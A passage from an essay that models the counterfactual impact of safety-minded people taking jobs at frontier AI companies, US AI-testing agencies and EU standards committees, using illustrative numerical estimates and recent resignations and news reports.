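Robinson's account doesn't fit the theory that companies absorb concerned staff. After three and a half years he still cared enough to resign, and Constantin quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He blamed the pace of work. A Chinese retelling of his essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, includes his complaint that staff were too busy sprinting to consider major changes. He concluded from this that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside. In the formula's terms, he was describing people who had mostly good aims but lacked discretion.

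Mrinank Sharma's account of Anthropic sounds more like a case of holding back. Sharma led a safeguards research team there and resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his resignation letter, in which he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, so we can't tell from the letter how much of his work this difficulty affected.

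Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week. Not all such departures are over catastrophic risk. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI that week over its advertising plans and the possibility that ChatGPT would manipulate users. Someone who counts resignations to estimate how long safety motivation lasts should leave out cases like hers.

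### Adjusting the estimate for lost motivation

None of these accounts shows how fast motivation fades, so a candidate has to guess at a rate. Suppose she loses a fifth of the remaining motivation gap each year after the first. Her free work is worth 20 points a unit in the first year, 17 in the second, 14.6 in the third and about 12.7 in the fourth, moving towards the indifferent replacement's 5. The average share of the gap that survives over the four years is:

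(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) / 4 = 0.738

About 74% of the motivation gap survives, which reduces it from 4.5 points to about 3.3. The competence gap stays at 0.85, so the candidate's total impact falls from 5.35 to 4.17. More generally, if a share r of the motivation gap survives from each year to the next, the average share of the original gap over T years is (1 − rᵀ) / [T(1 − r)].

| Share of the remaining gap lost each year | Average surviving over 2 years | Over 4 years | Over 10 years |
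|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 20% | 90% | 74% | 45% |
| 40% | 80% | 54% | 25% |

The rate of drift matters much more for a career than for a short appointment. Over four years, the job in the base example still beats an alternative worth 3 points unless she expects to lose nearly half of the remaining gap every year. If she would also drift in the alternative job, the comparison is even more favourable.

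The replacement's aims can change too. 80,000 Hours notes that people who work closely with AI systems find it easier to understand the systems' power and weaknesses, so an indifferent hire might become more concerned. If that raised the value of the replacement's free work from 5 points a unit to 8, the motivation gap would shrink to 3.6 even if the candidate didn't drift. A replacement who was already as concerned as the candidate might also drift at the same rate, and the two would stay equally motivated. In that case, with the earlier 70% chance of an equally concerned replacement, the candidate's expected impact falls only from 2.5 points to 2.1.

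The adjustment undervalues work that lasts. The preparedness framework Robinson helped draft was still OpenAI's policy when he left. Less than a month before his resignation, he was advertising for someone to edit the company's safety reports, and a good hire could have kept up the standard without him. A candidate who suspects she will drift can spend her free time in the first year on rules, automated tests and appointments that don't depend on how motivated she is in the fourth.

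### How departure differs from drift

When a person drifts, her employer loses only her motivation, but when she leaves, it also loses any advantage in skill she had over her replacement. Suppose the candidate's aims never change but, after the first year, she has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year, and an indifferent person then takes over. She can expect to be in the post for 74% of the four years, so her expected impact is 0.738 × 5.35 = 3.95 points, slightly less than the 4.17 she would have if she stayed and drifted.

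But she keeps her aims when she leaves. If her next job adds 3 points over a comparable period, it contributes about 0.8 points to the average and brings her total to 4.7. At these rates, leaving is better than drifting if the next job adds more than the 0.85 points that a fully drifted employee would still add. However, a former employee may not be able to get some jobs. 80,000 Hours points out that governments and independent evaluators may worry about her history, especially if she still owns shares in the company.

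Her departure may also leave the job unfilled. OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team when the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned in 2024. Suppose the candidate leaves after two years and the post stays empty for six months. If the original replacement would have stayed for all four years, half a year of that person's work is lost because she took the job, which lowers the four-year average by about one point. The deduction should usually be smaller, since the replacement might have left as well.

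### When leaving or warning adds something

The candidate's discretion already includes raising an alarm inside the company, since that is part of the job. Warning the public goes beyond the job, so the estimate should count its value separately. Suppose she has a 10% chance of discovering a serious danger and revealing it, an indifferent replacement has a 2% chance, and the warning would do 20 points of good. The possibility adds (0.10 − 0.02) × 20 = 1.6 points to her impact. It adds nothing if the replacement would have been just as willing to speak.

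A warning is more useful when it contains something outsiders don't know. Robinson described a failure in which a monitoring system raised the alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. A regulator can use that kind of detail. When Steven Adler left OpenAI and warned about the race to build AGI, Fortune (2025) reported that leading researchers had echoed his fears, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who called it a race "towards the edge of a cliff". The public could have heard the same warning from Russell, though an insider's agreement may persuade people who would ignore a professor.

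Resigning can also be a signal. J. Nathan Matias (2026), who knows Robinson and considers him unusually pragmatic, wrote that people should take notice when somebody like that decides a problem is too deep-rooted to solve from inside. 凤凰网 repeats a suggestion from sceptical online commentators that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they own and how much they have sold. Those figures are relevant to motive, because someone who is already rich can more easily afford to leave, but they have no bearing on whether Robinson's criticisms are correct. Kokotajlo's departure was stronger evidence of motive, because he was prepared to give up shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. The company ended its use of such agreements after a public outcry in 2024.

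A candidate shouldn't take a junior job mainly to blow the whistle. Rogero argues that companies will reserve the most worrying information for senior staff, that an employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and that the evidence may never be clear enough to convince outsiders. Someone who resigns quietly, or repeats a familiar warning, may give up her influence without achieving anything.

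Whether resigning is worthwhile depends heavily on what the employee could still do in the post. For example, the head of evaluations has a counterfactual impact of 8.83 points over a four-year term and is halfway through it. Her next job would add 3 points over a full four-year term. By resigning now she would give up about 2.9 points, so the resignation and any warning that goes with it must do at least that much good. If the company has already cut her discretion to 0.18, the loss is only about 0.3 points.

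## Estimates for jobs at frontier AI companies

What someone gives up by resigning depends on what the job let them do, which varies widely within the same company. The input that matters most in the estimate is different for a safety researcher, a manager who decides whether a model is ready for release, and an engineer who makes models more capable.

### The argument for taking the job

Someone who thinks frontier AI companies are dangerous may still want to work at one. The company will fill the vacancy with or without her, and the other finalist is probably about as able but less worried about safety. If she takes the job, the company gets roughly the same amount of work done and has one more employee looking for what could go wrong. Colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so if she is persuasive, she may also change what her whole team assumes. Some supporters of this argument extend it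 to engineers who make models more capable. Those engineers may see developments that the safety team doesn't, and managers may find it harder to dismiss their worries than those of a member of the safety team.

The formula shows why the argument is attractive. If she and the replacement hire are equally able, the competence gap is zero and m, the value of the work the employer directs, drops out of the comparison. Only the motivation gap remains, which is positive whenever she has some discretion and would use it better than the replacement would. She then does some good even if the assigned work is harmful, because the same harm would happen without her.

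The argument applies only when a job gives its holder a lot of freedom to act on a concern about catastrophe and the replacement would lack that concern. These conditions seldom occur together, because jobs with that freedom attract other people who have the concern. An indifferent replacement is most likely in jobs where the holder's concern can change very little.

### A safety researcher

A safety researcher usually has a say in what she studies, how she studies it and what she tells colleagues about the results. The company decides how much computing power she gets, what she may publish and whether anyone uses her findings. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the highest-impact anywhere for people who suit them, partly because insiders can experiment on stronger models with better equipment. It also thinks the work can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases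 it.

Her freedom depends on how many colleagues share her concern. In *Ten people on the inside*, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagines a rushed company where only ten people take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. They can start projects without much permission, but they have so little influence that the company will tolerate only measures that are cheap, use little computing power and make little extra work for others.

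Readers of the essay disagreed about how much such a group could do. In the discussion *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, one reader defended the assumption that its ten members would get about 3% of the company's computing power. Another started from 1%, since ten people would be about 1% of a thousand researchers, then lowered the figure to perhaps 0.3% because the company would value their projects less than everyone else's. He thought 0.3% was enough for useful research but was more pessimistic about putting safety measures into practice, since almost any useful measure would disrupt other people's work.

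The situation at Anthropic is nearly the reverse. One participant, who had talked to many people leaving AI companies, usually advised them to stay if the company had very few safety staff, but made an exception for Anthropic. Many people there would try to adopt reasonable precautions, so one more adds much less, although a researcher might still join to produce findings that other companies can use.

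The table compares a job at each kind of company. The values for competence and for the work itself come from the base example, and the rest are guesses.

| | Few concerned staff | Many concerned staff |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the replacement is equally concerned | 50% | 90% |
| Expected competence gap | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| Expected motivation gap | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Candidate's expected impact | 2.55 | 2.18 |

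The totals are close, but most of the candidate's value at the careless company comes from her motives, while at the other company most of it comes from her being better at research than the runner-up.

The second column assumes that concerned researchers choose equally good questions, which is doubtful when people disagree so strongly about which alignment research reduces risk. Suppose the candidate's free work is worth 20 points a unit and an equally concerned runner-up's is worth 15. With a discretion of 0.5, her impact against that person is 3.75 points, of which 2.5 come from her better choice of questions. If the runner-up's free work is worth 25 points a unit, her impact is −0.75. So for a research post on a strong safety team, judgment is probably the largest part of the difference between them. It is also the part a candidate is worst placed to assess, since she naturally thinks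 her own research agenda is better.

Some critics think that neither researcher would do any good. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic cannot catch up with engineers who keep making the models more complex and more connected, that their techniques help the companies sell more useful products, and that their studies of dangerous abilities give other researchers ideas for building those abilities. If both the assigned and the freely chosen work are worth −5 points a unit, a candidate who is 10% more productive than her replacement adds half a point of harm, even if her intentions are good.

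### A manager who decides whether a model is ready

A release manager decides which tests must finish before a launch, what counts as passing and whether to recommend a delay, but seldom makes the final decision. The Brookings essay *Researchers united* says that no employee may be able to stop a risky release alone. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the leaders who control that money will want a return on it.

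She therefore has the most influence over the decisions that cost the company least. Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, lists many good things that Anthropic might do but is wary of any plan that relies on the company doing them when they would badly hurt its commercial success. A release manager might often win a week for further tests but never get a finished model withheld. Suppose short delays account for 40 of the 100 points in her job and she gets her way on half of them, while decisions to withhold a model account for the other 60 and she never gets her way on those. Her discretion is then 20 out of 100, or 0.2.

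The company will probably want someone who can ship a complicated product on time, so the other finalists may come from engineering or product management as well as safety teams. The replacement could well be indifferent to safety, but this isn't certain. Brookings notes that when people resign from AI companies because they can't affect the companies' direction, their replacements often have similar ideas.

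The value of the work the employer directs, m, is uncertain, because running an orderly release process might prevent mistakes or might mainly get powerful models to customers sooner. This uncertainty hardly matters here. Against an indifferent replacement who is 90% as productive and whose free work is worth 5 points a unit, the manager's impact is 3.9 points if m is 10, 3.1 if m is 0 and 2.3 if m is −10, and the motivation gap is 3 points in all three cases.

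If the replacement has a 50% chance of being equally concerned, the expected motivation gap falls to 1.5 points, still larger than the competence gap for any of those values of m. If the manager could persuade executives to withhold a model in even one case in four, her discretion would rise to 0.35 and the motivation gap against an indifferent replacement would rise to 5.25 points. A candidate should ask when the company last delayed a launch against the product team's wishes, and who made that decision. If nobody can think of an example, her discretion may be close to zero, and then the sign of m matters a great deal.

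### An engineer who makes models more capable

The company sets the targets for engineers who train larger models or make training more efficient. These engineers may have plenty of technical freedom in how they meet the targets, but a colleague indifferent to safety would use most of that freedom in the same way, to produce a better model sooner. The estimate should therefore count as discretion only the choices that someone concerned about safety would make differently. She might report a strange behaviour that others would ignore, delay a training run until somebody explains a suspicious result, or spend an afternoon helping the safety team.

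80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles apply for other roles instead. An applicant who agrees needs a new estimate, because the new job may have a tenth of the discretion and a different sign for m. Her likely replacement is also different, since the runner-up for a general engineering job comes from the whole field, where perhaps one person in three would be as concerned about safety as she is.

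80,000 Hours disputes a cruder argument for such work, that taking a slightly harmful job at an AI company makes no difference because so many people apply that somebody else would do it anyway. It replies that the person who gets the offer will probably do the harmful work better than the next applicant would. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce and that another willing applicant therefore increases the total work done.

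The point about doing the work better addresses the competence gap, which counts against the more productive person when m is negative, but it doesn't address the motivation gap. A concerned engineer adds some harm by being good at her assigned work and prevents some by how she uses her discretion. She has to compare the two to know whether she should expect to make matters better or worse.

Suppose each unit of assigned work does 10 points of harm, so m is −10. The candidate's competence is 1 and the replacement's is 0.9. The candidate's free work is worth 20 points a unit, and the replacement's is worth nothing. Then:

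V₁ = (1 − d)(−10) + 20d = −10 + 30d

V₂ = 0.9(1 − d)(−10) = −9 + 9d

V₁ − V₂ = −1 + 21d

With a discretion of 0.1, the competence gap is −0.9 and the motivation gap is 2, so hiring her improves matters by 1.1 points. With a discretion of 0.03, the gaps are −0.97 and 0.6, so hiring her makes matters worse by 0.37 points. The gaps cancel when discretion is 1/21, or about 0.048. If output is proportional to hours, that is a little under two hours of a forty-hour week.

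The break-even point moves when the assumptions change. Each row of the next table changes one thing and keeps the rest of the example.

| Change to the example | Break-even discretion |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| The replacement is 96% as productive | 2.0% |
| The replacement is half as productive | 20.0% |
| A fifth of the remaining motivation gap fades each year, over four years | 6.3% |
| There is a 35% chance that the replacement is equally concerned | 6.8% |
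| There is a 20% chance that the company hires nobody instead | 12.3% |

The last row quantifies 80,000 Hours' point about the shortage of talent. If the company can't find another engineer, the harmful work gets done only if the candidate takes the job, so she is responsible for all the harm she does, not just a tenth of it. At a discretion of 0.1, a one-in-five chance of this turns an improvement of 1.1 points into a loss of 0.52. Combining the table's chances that the company hires nobody and that any replacement is equally concerned raises the break-even to nearly 16%.

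### When nobody can measure discretion that finely

A candidate can't tell from an interview whether her discretion would be 0.03 (an hour and a quarter a week) or 0.1 (four hours). If she listed the job's decisions and guessed her share of each, she might be able to distinguish 0.1 from 0.5, but not 0.03 from 0.1. For a job like this one, she therefore can't tell from the estimate whether she would do good or harm.

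If the two values are equally likely, her expected impact is about 0.37 points, which is positive. But a person who wants the job can easily talk herself from 3% to 7%, and a result that depends on so small a difference should not count as a reason to take the job or to condemn someone who took it.

Comparing the job with her best alternative is easier. If the alternative is worth 3 points, the engineering job is better only if her discretion exceeds 19%. She may be unable to tell whether her discretion is 3% or 10%, but she can probably tell that it is below 19%, and she can then turn the offer down without settling whether the job's impact would be positive. If the engineering job is her only way to work on AI risk, the estimate doesn't help much, and she has to decide on other grounds, including the moral objections to doing harmful work herself.

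Instead of estimating a percentage, she could list, before accepting, what she would do in an ordinary month that an indifferent engineer wouldn't, and show the list to somebody who has done the job. If it contains only "raise concerns", she should assume that her discretion is below the break-even. A more specific item, such as a weekly review in which engineers can send a result back for further tests, is evidence that she would have more discretion.

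### Rogero's three assumptions

Joe Rogero calls the argument for joining "Better me than the alternative". He says it assumes that the candidate won't do the job better than another engineer would, that she will meaningfully improve safety, and that she has no better way to help outside the company because policy is hopeless. He accepts that the assumption about skill may be true, but he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on it. He thinks the assumption about safety is unpromising and the one about policy is plainly mistaken.

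The assumption about skill is stronger than the argument needs. A candidate can be somewhat better than her replacement at harmful work and still improve matters, provided her discretion is above the break-even level. If her replacement would produce 96% as much as she does, 2% discretion is enough, but if she is twice as productive as her replacement, she would need 20%. So Rogero's worry applies mainly to exceptional engineers, whom the companies try hardest to recruit.

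The argument depends on improving safety, because that amounts to having a positive motivation gap. Rogero's doubts about steering a company from inside or blowing the whistle are reasons to expect low discretion. They are persuasive for the engineer but weaker for the release manager, who only needs to win some short delays, and for a researcher whose company lets her choose her own questions. However, the other candidates for that researcher's job probably share her concern for safety, which shrinks the gap for a reason Rogero doesn't mention.

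An insider might also improve safety by learning things early. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris's median guess is that the information he would get by joining a frontier company would be as useful as knowing now what he would otherwise know two and a half months later. That could matter a lot if something dangerous developed within weeks, but it is a modest advantage in a slower crisis. The replacement would get the same information, so it adds to the candidate's impact only if she would do more with it.

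The assumption about policy is not really part of the argument. A candidate can believe that laws and treaties are humanity's best hope and still be a poor lobbyist, or be one of fifty good applicants for a policy job. She needs to know whether her best alternative would have more impact than this post, after allowing for whoever would otherwise have done the alternative job. Rogero thinks policy is promising because many officials worry in private, much of the American public supports regulation, and a crisis can change minds quickly. These points bear on the value of the field, but they don't show how much this engineer would add to it.

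Still, Rogero is right that people who make the argument often compare the job with doing nothing. He suggests working instead at research organisations such as METR and Redwood, or at policy groups that need technical staff. 80,000 Hours notes that government institutes can't match what AI companies pay, so a qualified applicant to one may displace nobody. For the engineer in the example, any alternative worth more than 1.1 points is better than the company job, even with the more generous estimate of her discretion.

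### Is the assigned work harmful?

The harmful case depends on m being negative, and well-informed people disagree about whether it is. Those who think it is negative say that faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. 80,000 Hours finds this simple argument very powerful. It advises readers to avoid most jobs at these companies, from model training to sales, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to be enthusiastic about the company's success.

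Some people argue, however, that delay has its own dangers. If the world's supply of computing power keeps growing while research slows, later progress could be more sudden, leaving less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. An unusually responsible leading company might also do some good by developing advanced AI before a careless one does. 80,000 Hours takes both arguments seriously but notes that the second works only if such a company exists.

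Carlsmith suggests a useful first approximation for the sign of m, which is that an employee should expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. If the institution does harm on balance, she should expect to do harm too, unless her own work pushes strongly enough the other way. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like, so he might enter a positive m for a typical job there. Rogero thinks every frontier company fails the test of noticing when its safety efforts aren't working, and would enter a negative m for the same job.

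The size of m also varies with the task. 80,000 Hours believes that training ever larger models speeds up progress the most, and that fine-tuning finished models or building applications speeds it up less. If m is −2 instead of −10, the break-even discretion in the example falls to about 1%.

In anonymous advice collected by 80,000 Hours, one contributor argues that a single person adds only a tiny amount to AI capabilities. About 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021, so one more would increase the total by 1/6,000, while a person concerned about AI risk could learn a great deal and later help shape the field's norms. This comparison is too favourable to joining. Researchers at a frontier company probably affect the pace of progress far more than the average conference author does. And if the whole field's work carries a risk of catastrophe, a very small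 share of that risk can still be a lot of harm.

The next table shows the engineer's impact for different values of m, first assuming the company would certainly replace her, then assuming a 20% chance that it would hire nobody.

| Value of assigned work, m | d = 0.03, certain replacement | d = 0.03, 20% chance of no hire | d = 0.1, certain replacement | d = 0.1, 20% chance of no hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
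| 10 | 1.57 | 3.32 | 2.90 | 4.52 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −10 | −0.37 | −2.12 | 1.10 | −0.52 |

If replacement is certain and her discretion is 0.1, Carlsmith and Rogero could disagree completely about m and still agree that she would do more good in the post than an indifferent engineer. That agreement disappears if the company might leave the post unfilled. Someone who thinks the work is good sees a vacancy as a loss she can prevent, while someone who thinks it is harmful sees a vacancy as the best available outcome. The two would give her opposite advice about the same offer, and more information about her rival would not resolve their disagreement.

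## Estimates for government agencies and standards bodies

Harm from the assigned work is a smaller worry at a government agency that tests AI models, because testing a model seldom makes it more capable. The larger uncertainty is how long the candidate would keep the post. Senior officials can have a great deal of discretion, but politicians may appoint and dismiss them for reasons that have little to do with skill or safety.

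### What the director of a testing agency decides

The director chooses which models and dangers to test first, how bad a result must be before the agency acts on it, and what to publish. Suppose test priorities account for 35 of the 100 points in her job, thresholds for 25, publication for 25 and hiring for 15, and she gets her way 60% of the time on each, so her discretion is 0.6. With the other numbers from the base example, her counterfactual impact is 9.7 points, compared with 8.83 for a company's head of evaluations.

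Her superiors can withdraw any of this discretion. If they take over publication completely, her discretion falls to 0.45 and her impact to 7.5 points. The loss could be greater in practice, since a company may ignore a bad result that won't be made public.

Something like this happened in the United States in 2026. The American testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), White House officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments while the government moved model testing towards a classified process. The centre had published more than 40 by then. The Standing is a little-known site, and the Associated Press (AP) confirms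 only part of its account. The AP story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), states that publication stopped and that Congress began asking why in August. Senator Ted Budd, one of the centre's supporters in Congress, argued in a June letter to the administration that more research by the centre's experts would help American AI developers compete (Budd, 2026).

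### Changes of director at the American centre

The Biden administration created the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), shifted its emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. He lost the post within days, and accounts of how differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official explained only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article was corrected because an earlier version said Burns would leave the centre.

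According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, The Washington Post reported instead that officials asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News likewise reported in *Third AI leader out in a year* that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to the company. The Associated Press wrote that the director was "hired and then fired within days" but gave no reason. Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

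The reason for Burns's removal matters more to anyone with a similar career than whether he had formally started, which is mostly a matter of paperwork. If the Post is right, a candidate who has worked at Anthropic should expect a poor chance of keeping a senior job under this administration, however well she does it. If the department simply came to prefer Fall, her past employer may not count against her.

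Fall had run the Office of Science at the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. He resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who had become director of NIST only on 30 June, also became acting director of the centre. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks, but sixteen weeks later the centre still had no permanent director.

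The public record doesn't show that Burns cared more about safety than the people who replaced him. Someone who has run a government science office or an engineering school could hold any view of catastrophic risk, and Burns's time at Anthropic is only weak evidence of his own view. The episode does show that a director's tenure can end quickly, and that the reason may be a past employer, which no candidate can change.

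By November the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

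Some critics fear that the new arrangement will lead the centre to soften or withhold findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. Both effects could occur together. Suppose the arrangement halves the director's discretion from 0.6 to 0.3 but doubles the value of the centre's work, because powerful people now act on its findings. Her impact rises from 9.7 points to 10.7. The motivation gap contributes 9 points either way, so the whole increase comes from the competence gap. If the value of the centre's work rises by only half, her impact falls to about 8 points.

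### Objections from the staff

Staff can also oppose the appointment of a director or senior scientist. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the AI Safety Institute. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and was well known for taking the danger of misaligned AI seriously. The staff reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The Commerce Department named him the institute's head of AI safety that April.

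These objections concerned the same quality that would give a candidate a motivation gap. The staff may have cared about safety too, and worried that someone with strong prior beliefs would find what he expected. But a new director relies on existing staff to carry out her tests. If their distrust reduced her output by a tenth, the impact of the director in the example would drop from 9.7 points to 8.1. She might win them over by publishing her methods or letting a sceptical colleague choose some of the tests.

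### When the director may not last

A simple calculation shows how much insecurity can cost. Suppose a motivated director would add 10 points if the government kept her, compared with whoever would have held the post if she had never taken it. The odds that it keeps her are even. If it removes her, the backlash brings in a successor who is worse by 4 points than that other person would have been. Her expected impact is:

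0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3

A candidate who enters 10 is mistaken because she is considering only the job she hopes to have. Entering 5 is also wrong because it leaves out the effect of her removal on the agency.

The 4-point loss is the most speculative number here. An administration that has just dismissed someone for her connections may look for a replacement with none, and so pass over most people who have worked on AI safety, or it may leave the post empty. But it may also appoint the person it would have appointed anyway, in which case the loss is zero and her expected impact is 5 points. Even with the full loss, the job has a positive expected impact if her chance of staying is above 4/14, or about 29%.

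Her expected impact also depends on when she is removed. The calculation assumes that she achieves nothing before she goes, which is about right for someone who lasts four days. If she were removed after the first year of a four-year term, she would already have added 2.5 points, and the worse successor would lose only 3 points over the remaining three years. Her expected impact would then be 4.75.

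A director can improve her odds of staying by picking fewer public fights. She might then add only 7 points if she stays, but her chance of staying might rise to 80%. Her expected impact would be 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 points, compared with 3 if she fights over everything. The risk, as for a company's head of evaluations, is that she keeps holding back indefinitely.

The candidate's impact also depends on the runner-up's chance of being kept in the post. Suppose the runner-up is nearly as concerned about catastrophic risk and has never worked for a company the government dislikes. Compared with an indifferent director, the runner-up would add 8 points if kept, which is 90% likely, and lose the same 4 points otherwise. The runner-up's expected value is then 6.8 points and the candidate's is 3. Although the candidate is the better director, her taking the post would make the outcome 3.8 points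 worse, so she should probably hope that the runner-up gets it.

Less prominent posts may compare well with the directorship. A staff scientist who designs the tests might add only 4 points, but if she has a 90% chance of staying and her departure would provoke no backlash, her expected impact is 3.6 points. The 90% may be too high. The White House is unlikely to vet her individually, but it can still close her programme, and the centre has lost staff as well as directors.

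### Who sits on a standards committee

Employers often pay for the time that volunteers spend on standards committees. One such committee is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to write AI standards.

Its texts matter because the European Union's AI Act leaves technical detail to standards. The Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select staff, to manage risks and use suitable data. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Companies may prove compliance in another way, but few will want to.

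The Act deals with the largest general-purpose models mainly through a separate code of practice, so someone worried about catastrophe could easily overrate JTC 21. A strong JTC 21 standard on risk management would affect catastrophic risk less directly, for instance if companies applied its procedures to their frontier models or if other countries copied the text.

To take part, an expert usually joins a national standards body, which may charge a fee, and asks to become one of its delegates. Nobody publishes a membership list. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to belong to JTC 21 (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

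| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire that seems to show the opposite, with civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts making up more than half of the committee. Neither figure comes from a complete list, since the Commission has put the membership at more than 200. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a reason to advertise their membership on LinkedIn, so the first count may overrepresent them. The questionnaire came from the committee's own group on inclusiveness and may have attracted answers from people who care about that subject.

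The two figures may also differ because the questionnaire and the campaigners classified consultants differently. If consultants are counted as independent, as the questionnaire may have done, the campaigners' data would give companies 38% and everyone else 62%. Whether a consultant is independent depends on who is paying, and consultants on the committee don't have to reveal their clients.

### Who pays, and who turns up

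Experts or their employers generally pay for travel and hotels. A multinational can join the national bodies of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described to Corporate Europe Observatory hearing people from seven countries give much the same opinion, then learning that all seven had the same line manager.

The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. According to the European Commission, their average annual grants for all standards work, including AI, are €1.65 million for the small-business group, €1.37 million for the consumer group, €833,000 for the environmental group and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). These grants pay for only limited participation. In a presentation at a January seminar, published by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC complains that only "professional" standardisers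 can afford to participate. It can try to influence votes through the 34 national bodies, but it does not have an expert for each one. It also has a formal right to give an opinion, which it describes as nice to have but with "limited teeth".

Even the people on the lists often don't take part in the work. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people followed what was going on and that at most five wrote the standards.

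A standards working group has no fixed number of members and no shortlist of candidates, so if an expert concerned about safety doesn't join, most likely no one will take her place. The company employees in the group would have been there anyway. Her counterfactual impact is therefore the difference between the text they would write with her in the room and the text they would write without her.

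A few roles have a single holder: the editor of a document, the convenor of a working group, and the head of a national delegation. The person who would otherwise fill one of these roles may well be a company's employee. Corporate representatives edited six of seven international AI standards with a named editor that JTC 21 was drawing on, and Microsoft staff regularly led at least three national delegations. But industry doesn't hold every such role. For example, the small-business group convenes the working group responsible for the risk-management standard.

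A company's delegate to a committee may fear catastrophe as much as anyone and still have to defend the company's position. So it is often more useful to know who pays a rival candidate than what that candidate believes. An unpaid expert has almost complete discretion over what to argue for, but most of it will fail.

### How consensus works

Standards bodies define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major group concerned. It does not require unanimity. In a working group, one member who keeps making a reasoned objection can hold up a clause, because the others have to try to resolve it before moving on. The convenor has a good deal of power because they judge whether the others have tried hard enough.

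An objector can still be outvoted. CEN and CENELEC's *Development process in CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committees* provides for decisions by simple majority, with one vote per country. A finished draft then normally goes to a public enquiry and a formal vote of the national members. A lone expert can therefore block a decision only as long as nobody is prepared to force a vote, or if she has persuaded her own national body and enough others.

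Adding text can be easier than blocking it. Work on a new standard often begins with a blank page and an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies submit their internal policies at this stage, which shapes all the later work. An independent expert can also influence the standard this way if she submits a usable draft early.

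JTC 21's argument over the word "risk" gives some idea of what people can achieve by taking part in a standards committee. Many in the industry wanted to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. In that standard, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. According to one expert who sat on both committees, the international committee had never challenged this understanding of risk, which would have let companies weigh harm to people against opportunity and profit. People in JTC 21 did challenge it, and the committee went through the text line by line.

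The objectors deserve at most part of the credit, because the Commission also assessed the international standard and ruled it unsuitable. It might have rejected the text even if no one had objected. The dispute also delayed work on the quality-management standard by more than a year.

### When the boards suspended the usual process

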